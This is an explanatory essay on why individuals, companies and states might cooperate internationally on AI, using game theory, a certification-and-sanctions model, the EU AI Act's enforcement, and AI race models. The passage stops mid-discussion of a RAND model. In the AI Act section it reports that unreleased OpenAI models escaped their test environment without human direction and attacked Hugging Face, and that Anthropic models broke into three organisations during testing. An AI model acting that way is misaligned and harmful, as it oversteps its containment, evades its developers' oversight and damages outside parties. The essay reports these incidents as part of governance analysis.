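# Why individuals, companies and states would cooperate internationally on AI, and how their reasons change as AI grows more capable

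## Who could cooperate on AI, on what, and for what reward

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) covers whatever people, companies and governments in different countries do together to develop AI, make it safer or settle who may use it. It ranges from two laboratories writing a paper together to a possible treaty capping the power of the largest systems. Cooperation that requires little sacrifice is easy to explain, but when the parties must give up a lot, it depends on what each expects in return, which can change as AI grows more capable. For example, a government that readily signs a standard for software that reads X-rays may refuse to slow down a system that could do most of its scientists' work.

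### The actors

Individuals, companies and states could all cooperate on AI. Individuals include the researchers who invent methods, the employees who build products (and can refuse or quit) and the citizens who vote, buy and live with the results. Companies include the developers that train AI models, the chip makers that supply the processors and the cloud firms that rent out data centres. Developers that build the most capable models of their day are called frontier developers. States divide into the leading powers (the United States and China) and everyone else.

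States without a frontier developer want different things from cooperation than states with one. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, put Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5 per cent, for example, and its AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. They warn that Europe may have to choose between depending deeply on foreign systems and becoming economically and strategically marginal. Cooperation may be Europe's only way to take part in frontier AI, whereas for the United States and China it mostly means giving something up.

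Actors of the same kind can also want different things. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues at the nonprofit Foresight Institute, lists long-term profit, intellectual progress and doing good in the world as separate reasons to build advanced AI, each of which calls for a different incentive to cooperate. The report also describes a 2017 survey by Seth Baum, who tried to find every project in the world with human-level AI as its goal and found 45. Just over half were in the United States, many shared staff or worked together, and the few in China or Russia all had strong ties to international academia or to Western organisations. Duettmann and her colleagues took this as a sign of a fairly cooperative field. The number of connected projects supports that reading, but counting projects gives a university group the same weight as DeepMind.

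### What they can do together

The easiest form of cooperation is shared research, such as joint papers, common data and published safety methods, because the parties would do much of this work anyway. Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the Precipice*, suggested an especially easy version, a kind of "AI safety helpline" that any developer could use anonymously and for free, without disclosing what it was working on.

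Common standards cost more, because agreeing on a test or a technical rule means that somebody has to redesign a product. The party whose existing practice becomes the standard pays least. Incident warnings, in which one party tells the others that its system has failed or that criminals have misused it, can damage a company's reputation, reveal some of its secrets and perhaps lead to a lawsuit.

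Limits on development require even greater sacrifices. A party that accepts a pause, or a ceiling on compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI), gives up capability it could have had, and if the others cheat, it loses its position too. Each party therefore needs ways to verify that the others are keeping the agreement. Duettmann and her co-authors thought this would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Satellites can spot an enrichment plant, but a dangerous AI project may look much like a harmless one.

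In a joint project, the parties pool money, staff and machines to build one system, and each gives up sole control of the result. The usual models are the European particle physics laboratory CERN, the ITER fusion reactor and the International Space Station.

This order is only rough, because what a country gives up by cooperating depends on its position. A small country with no developer of its own gives up almost nothing by joining a joint project, while the leading country gives up the most. Countries also have more reason to join when going alone is harder. Duettmann and colleagues observe that the space station attracted partners because joint projects can often outspend those who stay out. They worried that small groups might manage to build advanced AI by themselves and so have less reason to join. That worry now seems less justified for frontier AI, since Negele and colleagues find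 that compute and capital are among the main shortages even in Europe.

Both the 2017 and the 2018 documents advise starting with the easier forms of cooperation (safety research, exchanges of talent and shared benchmarks) so that the parties build trust and working habits before they need them for something harder. This is sensible, but trust built through work on benchmarks might not survive a dispute over a frontier model.

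### Incentives, markets and resources

An actor's incentive to cooperate is the difference between two expected results:

incentive = expected result if it cooperates − expected result if it does not

"Expected" means that each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. "Result" includes whatever the actor cares about, such as money, security, prestige or other people's welfare. If the difference is positive, cooperating is the better choice for the actor.

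As an invented example, suppose a developer earns 60 at home and could earn another 30 in a foreign market, where the regulator requires safety tests that cost 10. With the tests the developer ends up with 60 + 30 − 10 = 80, and without them it has 60, so its incentive to cooperate is +20. Now suppose the tests also take several months, and the delay cuts by five percentage points the developer's chance of being first to build a system worth 1,000. That is an expected loss of 50, so the incentive falls to −30, even though the foreign market is worth as much as before.

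Two rewards often come up in arguments about AI: market access and resource access. Market access is permission to sell products and services in a given territory. A toy factory in Shenzhen follows the European Union's toy-safety rules because it wants European customers, even if its owner disagrees with them. Resource access is a share in what AI needs or produces, including compute, energy, the models themselves, and the income and power they bring. It works like a shared irrigation canal, where each farmer gets water in return for clearing a stretch and keeping to the rota. A farmer who breaks the rules can't grow a crop at all, which is worse than losing a place to sell it.

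The two rewards also give different parties bargaining power. Any state with enough well-off customers can grant or refuse market access, but only those who hold the chips, power stations or best models can offer a share of them. If these resources came to matter more than markets, countries whose main asset is their consumers would lose much of their influence to the resources' owners.

### From narrow AI to superintelligence

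Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a few related tasks, such as a chess program or an X-ray reader. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. Negele and colleagues define AGI somewhat less strictly, as AI that can do "most economically useful cognitive work", and note that some researchers avoid the term or prefer "transformative AI".

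Today's leading models fall between narrow AI and AGI. The best-known attempt to measure their progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

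In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper behind the method, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, reports that horizons were by then doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

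The trend in these numbers is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent however he handled the uncertainty in the human timings. It also found that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a reported horizon of one working week could be anything from about two days to more than two weeks.

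A long time horizon also doesn't amount to AGI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the models are compared with people more like a new hire or a freelancer than someone who knows the project, and that the tasks are much tidier than most paid work. Models are weaker on tasks that can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design AI evaluations that its own researchers could use, and Faisal reports that none was good enough, though the best was "borderline above the bar" and every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

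The speed of AI progress may matter more for cooperation than the level of capability. Horizons that double every seven months grow a little more than threefold in a year, while horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold. If the faster pace held, horizons would grow a hundredfold during a two-year negotiation. Governments would have to bargain over what AI will be worth when the talks end, and they may well disagree about that.

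### Two games

An actor's best choice often depends on what others choose, and game theory is the mathematics of such situations. For example, suppose two developers in rival countries, A and B, can each test their next model thoroughly, which counts here as cooperation, or rush it out. Each cell below shows A's payoff on the left and B's on the right, and higher numbers are better.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

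| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested.

The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The table becomes a stag hunt if the developer that rushes while the other tests gets 2 instead of 4 and the other payoffs stay the same. This could happen if the rushed model causes an accident that hurts its developer.

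**Stag hunt**

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A rushes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A should test if B tests (3 beats 2) and rush if B rushes (1 beats 0), so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, testing brings A 3*p* on average and rushing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A's incentive to cooperate is the difference, 2*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives −1 for every value of *p*.

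In a stag hunt, reassurance is enough. Inspections, a good record or a public commitment can raise *p* enough that developers choose to test. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance alone does not work, because a developer gains by rushing even when it is certain its rival will test. Somebody has to change the payoffs, either with a penalty of more than 1 for rushing or with a payment of more than 1 for testing, which is the idea behind proposals to share AI's benefits. Verification still helps, since nobody can punish a breach they cannot see.

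Repetition can also help, because developers that expect to face the same choice year after year may hold back for fear of losing the other's cooperation later. But if one side can win the race for good, there is no next round, and that reason to hold back disappears. Formal race models replace the invented payoffs with variables such as speed, risk and the size of the prize. Much of the disagreement about AI cooperation is about whether the gain from rushing alone will be closer to the 4 or the 2 as AI improves.

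### How the question arose

In May 2017, before today's models existed, six people discussed these incentives at a Prague workshop held by an institute that GoodAI, an AI company based in the city, had set up. They expected first-mover advantage, what an actor gains by reaching a capability before its rivals, to decide the race to AGI. Afanasjeva and colleagues wrote that the first general system would improve exponentially and that others would struggle to catch up. Developers might then cut safety work first, because it is slow and tedious.

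A second workshop, in Tokyo that October, brought together fourteen people from companies, universities and research institutes. In one exercise, they considered what motivates each stakeholder, what levers it has, and what could give it a reason to cooperate. In their account of the day, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote that ordinary progress in narrow AI was unlikely to start a "winner takes all" race, though firms would compete, mostly for talent. They thought AGI might be different, and guessed that a widely recognised race for a self-improving version could begin in "possibly 15 years".

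The group wrote down counter-assumptions beside these working assumptions. One was that a sufficiently powerful specialised system might also set off a race. Another was that AGI might turn out to be a "Swiss Army Knife" of narrow systems with different owners, which would spread power more evenly. The participants left some difficult questions open, including how to make the winner of a race keep promises made before winning. Rosa and colleagues thought that "it needs to be okay to come second", which any agreement would have to ensure.

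The Foresight Institute's 2018 report called for a comprehensive map of the actors' motives and included a sample from GoodAI as a start. It was also more pessimistic about what such a map would show. Duettmann and colleagues wrote that ordinary economic incentives might not outweigh the "unprecedented advantages" of AGI, and that an appeal to the good of humanity would not move everyone. They also found the nuclear comparison discouraging, because few leaders find a nuclear attack attractive in itself, whereas building AI can be profitable. These concerns depend on the size of the reward, so ordinary trade might work well for narrow AI, where no single reward is that large.

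## The view that access to markets is enough to secure cooperation

Companies often follow foreign rules, even without a treaty, because they want foreign customers. When the European Union passed its data protection law, the GDPR, in 2016, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted European privacy policy to keep their access to Europe. The law has influenced company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries, according to Trager, Harack and colleagues in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, and those who think market access is enough expect AI rules to spread the same way.

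There are good arguments for this view. Training a frontier model is a huge one-off expense, and a developer recovers it by selling the same model in as many countries as possible. Making a separate version for each country costs extra, so the developer has reason to build to the strictest rules among the markets it can't afford to lose. It needn't agree with those rules or trust its rivals, who must meet the same rules to sell in the same place. If a group of countries buys only from countries that keep certain standards, exporters elsewhere will also press their own governments to join. Market access is easy to offer too, because it doesn't require anyone to hand over chips, money or secrets.

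### How a certification scheme would work

Trager and his co-authors would apply this incentive to whole countries. Their scheme covers only civilian AI, meaning everything except systems that a state builds under its own authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence.

Governments would begin by founding an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would write minimum safety standards with national regulators and companies. Each member would put the standards into its own law and enforce them through licences. In one version, a company would need a licence to train any model that takes more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the calculations a computer does during training). Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would also need a licence, and would have to turn away unlicensed projects. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International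 Agreements on AI Safety*, found that rival treaty proposals set training thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A lower threshold places the burden of the rules on more developers.

Next, the IAIO would check that each state had passed the required laws and could enforce them. It would certify states and leave companies to their national regulators, partly to protect secrets. An international inspector at a frontier developer could learn how its models work, which the developer's home government would be unlikely to want. A small country without the means to inspect its own companies could ask the IAIO to do it.

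The certificate would matter because members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. Developers in those states, and manufacturers that had used their AI, would lose their customers in every member state. Members could also refuse to sell chips to uncertified states, but that would be a threat over resources rather than markets.

A country that punishes outsiders loses trade, so each member would normally prefer to leave the punishing to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the import ban a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from uncertified states would lose its own certificate, so enforcement would happen by default. They expect this to make the agreement more robust, though harder to launch. They warn that if an important market left, the resulting cascade could weaken or end the agreement.

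Similar arrangements already exist in aviation, shipping and banking. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines but leaves punishment to national regulators. If the American regulator finds that a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Ports can detain ships from countries that break maritime standards. In banking, the Financial Action Task Force rates countries' defences against money laundering, and the share that complied with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold.

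Trager and colleagues take these results as a sign that the same approach could work for AI, though they concede that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. Engineers also built much safer aircraft over those 75 years, so the figures are weaker evidence than they look. Trager and colleagues cite better evidence from a study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. It found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims, though governments may attach trade penalties mainly to treaties they already intend to keep.

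Market access is also harder to control for AI than for aviation. An aircraft has to land where inspectors can check it, while a model can reach its users over the internet. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a water pump whether its designer used AI from an uncertified state. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. They also note that the great powers broadly agree about air safety but have somewhat divergent interests in AI, and that some might use AI inspections to spy on a rival's best companies.

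An import ban could also break trade law. The World Trade Organization considers how important a restriction's aim is, how much the restriction contributes to that aim, how much it limits trade, and whether a milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues think their controls would probably pass this test, provided they reduce the risks.

### Joining, complying and cheating

Getting a developer to join such a scheme is a separate problem from getting it to follow the rules once it has joined. In a simple model that separates the two, the developer can join and follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay out.

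| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | value of membership, compared with staying out |
| C | cost of following the rules |
| G | extra gain from secretly breaking them |
| H | cost of hiding the breach |
| F | loss from a sanction, such as a fine or exclusion from the market |
| p(cheat) | probability that a cheat suffers the sanction |
| p(honest) | probability that an honest member suffers it by mistake |

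The developer can expect these results:

- Follow the rules: V − C − p(honest)F
- Secretly break them: V + G − H − p(cheat)F
- Stay out: 0

Following the rules is better than cheating when

V − C − p(honest)F > V + G − H − p(cheat)F

V appears on both sides and cancels out. Moving the sanctions to the left and everything else to the right gives the condition for compliance:

[p(cheat) − p(honest)] × F > G + C − H

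The right-hand side is the net gain from cheating, which is the extra profit plus the compliance costs the cheat avoids, minus the cost of concealment. The left-hand side is the deterrent, which depends on how much more likely a cheat is to suffer the sanction than an honest member. Because V has dropped out, a large market does nothing by itself to keep a member honest. It helps only if the regulator can take away access to it, so that the value of access becomes part of F.

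An honest developer will prefer joining to staying out only if V − C − p(honest)F is also above zero. Because inspectors sometimes punish honest developers by mistake, a heavier sanction deters cheating but also makes joining less attractive. Catching more cheats strengthens compliance without putting honest developers off, and making fewer of these mistakes encourages both compliance and joining.

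Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion and faces a fine of 3 per cent, or €1.2 billion. If cheating raises the chance of a sanction from 0.1, the chance of being sanctioned by mistake, to 0.6, the deterrent is 0.5 × €1.2 billion = €0.6 billion. The company does better by cheating whenever its net gain exceeds that amount. If the sanction is instead exclusion from a market worth €20 billion to the company over the years, the deterrent rises to 0.5 × €20 billion = €10 billion. The company would still want to join, because the expected cost of a mistaken exclusion is 0.1 × €20 billion = €2 billion, which leaves €18 billion to cover the cost of the rules.

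These results depend on inspectors being able to tell a safe developer from an unsafe one. Scholefield and her co-authors quote the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as saying that evaluations cannot yet show with confidence that a system is safe. If the tests were so poor that a cheating company had a 20% chance of being sanctioned and an honest one had a 10% chance, exclusion from the same market would deter cheating only when the gain from it was less than €2 billion.

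The value of joining also depends on who else has joined:

V = V₀ + ΔV × c

Here c is the share of the world market that the members cover, V₀ is what membership would be worth if they covered none of it, and ΔV is the extra value if they covered all of it. Setting the result of honest membership to zero gives the smallest coverage at which joining pays:

c* = [C + p(honest)F − V₀] / ΔV

Suppose that for another developer V₀ is zero, membership would be worth €50 billion at full coverage, the rules cost €8 billion and mistaken sanctions cost an expected €2 billion. It joins once the members cover more than a fifth of the world market. At 40 per cent coverage, membership is worth €20 billion, twice what it costs. If a large economy then leaves and coverage drops to 15 per cent, membership is worth €7.5 billion, which is less than the cost of the rules alone, so the developer leaves too. The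 cascade that Trager and colleagues worry about could happen this way. Because the value of membership depends on coverage, joining is also a stag hunt, in which each party wants to be a member only if it expects enough others to be.

### When the gain from cheating grows

Suppose that, for the company with the €1.2 billion fine and the €20 billion market, the net gain from cheating starts at €0.5 billion and doubles with each generation of models, while everything else stays the same. The fine deters cheating only for gains of up to €0.6 billion, so it works in the first generation but not the second. Exclusion from the market works through the fifth generation, when the gain is €8 billion, but fails in the sixth, when the gain is €16 billion. If inspectors caught every cheat and never made a mistake, exclusion would deter cheating for gains of up to the full €20 billion. It would then work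 in the sixth generation but fail in the seventh, when the gain would be €32 billion.

A regulator that controls access to a market can't take away more than that market is worth to a company. Once the company's net gain from cheating exceeds that value, better inspection no longer helps.

A defender of market access can reply that better AI will also be worth more to customers. If the value of the market grows as fast as the gain from cheating, the threat of exclusion will keep deterring cheating, and so will a fine set as a share of turnover. This reply is convincing for narrow AI, since a company that skips the tests on its X-ray software mainly gains more sales of that software. The gain from cheating and the value of the market then depend on the same customers, so they should rise and fall together.

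As AI systems approach AGI, the benefits of having one could stop depending on being allowed to sell it abroad. A developer could use a very capable system to invent products, trade on financial markets or build its own successor, and its government might want the system for military reasons.

Staying out can be valued at zero only if V is reduced by what the developer could earn outside from work the rules forbid. An outsider can do that work openly and spends nothing on hiding it. If a foreign market is worth €20 billion and forbidden work would bring in €16 billion, membership is worth only €4 billion. Growing capability can therefore weaken the reason to join by making forbidden work more profitable, even while foreign customers spend as much as ever.

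### What Europe's AI Act has shown so far

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a real test of this view, because it applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. These companies' duties began in August 2025. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that until August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could only engage with the companies informally.

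In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing makes it easier to prove compliance. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

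Kroet (2025) counted some 26 companies among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation. TechInformed noted that the first list included no Chinese developers.

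These signatures are limited evidence for the view, because companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) predicted that Meta would find its own way to comply. Better evidence for the pull of market access is that Meta and xAI publicly criticised the rules but still planned to meet them rather than give up their European users. The absence of Chinese companies is harder to interpret, since they may sell too little in Europe to care or may prefer to prove compliance in another way.

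On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it, and can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also punish a company for refusing to answer a request for information. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model with the EU, which had been asking for months. The approaching deadline may have helped, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

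It is less clear whether the Commission can exclude a company from the market. The Next Web lists this among the Commission's powers, but according to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request providers to" restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office can't restrict models and that fines are the most it can impose. He added that even a banned model might remain available online. If Scannell is right, the EU can threaten to fine the company in the example €1.2 billion, but not to exclude it from its €20 billion market.

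Enforcement can also expose the regulator to retaliation, which the model leaves out. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, President Trump threatened it with "substantial" tariffs. The United States, like the EU, can use access to its market as leverage, and if such threats make the Commission hesitate, p(cheat) falls for every American developer.

The first serious case came almost at once. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their isolated test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office as its new powers were about to begin. By early September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies.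 *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient.

On 6 December 2026, Stanciuc reported, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had obtained information from the two developers but had not yet shown how likely a breach is to bring a fine, or how large the fine would be.

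### AI that never reaches a market

The investigations may fail because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Both companies' models were in testing when they attacked outsiders, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as a test of whether the Act covers escaped models.

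The Commission told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover such cases. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, argued that nobody could read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world.

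Months before the incidents, Pistillo (2025) argued in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act covers most AI that a company uses for its own work. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes that precede its articles) treats a general-purpose model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The exemption for scientific research applies only to systems that a developer builds and uses solely for research, so a general model that also helps the legal department wouldn't qualify.

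Pistillo also sets out arguments on the other side. The same recital exempts models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The words "in the Union" are another difficulty, because a Californian company may run its best model only in California. Pistillo answers that the Act also applies where people in the EU use a system's output, for instance when a developer shares AI-generated research with its European staff. But a developer could avoid this by not sharing the research with them.

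Even a clear legal victory for the Commission would not answer a more basic objection, that the most valuable AI may never be for sale. Pistillo notes that the models companies use internally are often their most capable. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and developers can use such models to design the next ones. Internal use can raise G, and it also lowers both H and p(cheat), because a breach is easier to hide when no customer or outside tester sees the system.

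Defenders of market access can fairly reply that developers need revenue from customers to fund the next model, so losing a market also hurts the work they do in private. This holds as long as developers depend more on sales than on money from wealthy investors or governments.

The other is that a country can attach conditions to the seller as well as to the product. Trager and colleagues' licences would apply before training starts, whether or not the developer means to sell the model. Their import rules would also require that any AI used in developing a product come from a certified state. If a company kept its best system to itself and used it to design medicines, it would still need permission to sell the medicines. Much of the wealth that AI creates depends on selling something, and a regulator can ask how the company made what it sells, though tracing the AI behind a medicine is much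 harder than inspecting a chatbot.

This greatly extends the influence a regulator gets from controlling access to its market, but the most it can take away is still the value of that market. The rule on medicines also gives it no influence over AI whose output nobody sells, such as a weapon or a better AI system. For a government, the largest gain from such AI would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate all rivals. A government that expected to win one could accept the lost exports and compensate its developers for the customers they had given up.

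## The view that stronger AI makes racing the rational choice

A government that expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage may believe that cooperating means losing. Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote both statements to argue against them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), another critique, cites Vice President Vance's claim in Paris that only American leadership can "safeguard American AI".

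People who hold this view argue that the more capable AI becomes, the more a country gains by building it first. A company that builds a better AI for reading X-rays attracts some customers, but a rival can win them back the next year with a better product. AGI could speed up research of every kind, including research on AI, so the first country to have it might pull further ahead every month, and its rivals might never catch up. A country that slows down to make its AI safer therefore risks losing the lead if its rival doesn't slow down too.

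*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the argument into a formula:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Here ψ measures rivalry and is above zero. Suppose ψ is 1 and two countries each have a capability of 10, so that each has a security of 0. They face a prisoner's dilemma. If one pauses while the other advances to 12, the security of the country that paused falls to −2, although its own AI is as good as before. If both advance to 12, both are back at 0 and have taken the risks of haste without gaining any security.

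### How competition reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) contains the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, that is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

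The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins with an AI that works, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The letter *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap, Δ, and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. If the follower stays behind, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader's AI works, which comes to *s*(1 − *e*) on average. It is indifferent between the two when

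*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to

*s* = Δ/*e*

If the leader were any more careful than this, the follower would do better by overtaking. The leader's best choice is therefore Δ/*e*, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and argue in words, for the same reason, that the follower's gain from winning at that level of safety doesn't make up for the extra risk.

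With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. The follower could then win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which gains it nothing because staying behind is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

If AGI were worth twice as much to both winner and loser, everybody would make the same choices, because the formula doesn't include the size of the prize. The race becomes more dangerous when the loser gets a smaller share of the prize, because that raises enmity. The argument for racing therefore depends more on the claim that a loss would be permanent than on the claim that AGI would be enormously valuable.

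The formula also supports a more careful case for racing. A bigger lead leaves more room for safety, so a country could try to get far ahead and then use its lead to take precautions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) similarly distinguishes a frontrunner, which may pause from a position of strength, from a laggard, which has reason to cut corners. But a rival can also plan to get far ahead, and if both speed up equally, the gap stays the same.

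### Whether companies are friendlier rivals than states

Companies, unlike states, can lower enmity by owning shares in one another. Suppose two developers with an enmity of 1 each bought a third of the other. The winner would keep two thirds of the value it creates and the loser would get one third, half as much. Enmity would fall to 0.5, so at a gap of 0.2 the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. If each developer bought only a tenth of the other, enmity would fall just to 0.89 and safety would rise to about 0.22.

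Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) derive a related result from the same race model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In their version, developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. The winner then keeps less, so the loser has less to envy, which has an effect like reducing enmity.

Investors can hold stakes in AI developers, as Microsoft did when it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 (Levin and Maas, 2020, *Roadmap to a Roadmap*). An investor can also own shares in several competitors, and an engineer at the losing company can go and work for the winner. A losing government has no similar way to benefit from the winner's success, and may fear for its independence. Considering money alone, companies should therefore have lower enmity than states.

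Money may not be the main motive, though. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified competing by suggesting that their rivals would handle AI less safely. A developer that believes this has an extra reason to win, which grows with the size of the possible disaster. A shareholding would not remove that reason. Enmity between companies could also rise towards the level between states if governments started to treat their developers as part of national defence.

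### More teams and more information

The chance of disaster also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. The table below applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2. A μ of 2 means that the most capable team possible gains twice as much from its capability as any team can gain by dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
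|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When no team knows any capabilities, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it risks little by cutting its precautions. When every team knows all the capabilities, extra teams tend to narrow the gap between the top two, which leaves the leader less room to be careful.

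Surprisingly, more information is also usually harmful. If a team learns it is just behind a rival, both teams know that a small cut in safety could win it the race.

However, adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team seldom beats a large field. If both enmity and μ are low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than to know only their own.

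These results complicate the case for verification, because an inspector who checks whether a rival is keeping an agreement may also learn how close it is to winning. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while the rival is clearly years away. Near the end, it could have the opposite effect, because a laggard that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. However, the race model contains no agreement to verify, so it includes the harm from sharing information but not the main benefit, which is being able to check compliance.

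### When two countries can choose to slow down

In the race model, everyone is already competing. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries would choose to hold back.

The two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. One country reaches AGI first and gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

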